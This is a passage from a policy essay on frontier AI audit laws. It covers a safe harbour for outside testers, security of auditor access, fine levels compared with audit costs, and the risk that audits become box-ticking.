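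New auditors may also look for the same hazards as the old ones. The Illinois law covers catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An audit limited to these risks would have missed the use of Grok to digitally undress women and children, and would miss bad medical advice that harms people one at a time. These laws could leave such harms even less documented relative to catastrophic risks, because they give companies another reason to spend on testing for weapons and hacking risks.

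A statutory safe harbour would do more for people who study the neglected hazards, since many of them need only an ordinary account. The EU code asks signatories not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators they admit, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. It doesn't clearly cover people who test without being admitted. The whistleblower protections in Illinois cover employees.

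The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 are federal laws, so only Congress, not the states, can limit lawsuits under them. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention any protection for outside testers. Congress could add such protection by adopting conditions similar to those in the EU code and letting a court, rather than the company, decide whether a tester acted in good faith. This would require very little money and no licensing body. It would not stop a company from closing a tester's account or give the tester a version of the model with the safeguards off.

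### Security, cost and box-ticking

Compulsory access would expose sensitive material to more people. About 40 experts from AI companies, evaluators and policy institutions discussed this at a meeting described in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. They concluded that the field still lacks shared definitions of access, risk and appropriate safeguards. If a law required "full access" today, companies and auditors would argue about what that meant.

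The experts did not want less access, however, and proposed security controls much like those Hurel and colleagues recommend. Illinois similarly requires auditors to follow the developer's security protocols. This reduces the risk of theft, but a company could use a burdensome protocol to slow an auditor it dislikes. A regulator should be able to settle disputes over these protocols.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Koivula and Tlaie compare the $10–50 million contributions they propose to the average amount S&P 500 companies pay for financial audits. The Illinois penalties may be too small. If an AI audit cost $5 million, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one, though its reputation would suffer. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day would remove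 that incentive. Specialists are scarcer than money, and those checking whether a company followed its procedures are unavailable to attack its models.

The most serious of these objections is therefore that audits can become box-ticking. A company that promises little in its safety framework can easily pass a compliance audit, and Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks contained almost no commitments to look for unknown risks. The FRONTIER Act would help by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having verifiers judge whether the protections work. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures instead of approving the company's. A legislature could write this into an audit law by requiring the auditor to commission at least one adversarial test in which the developer chose neither the design nor the hazard.
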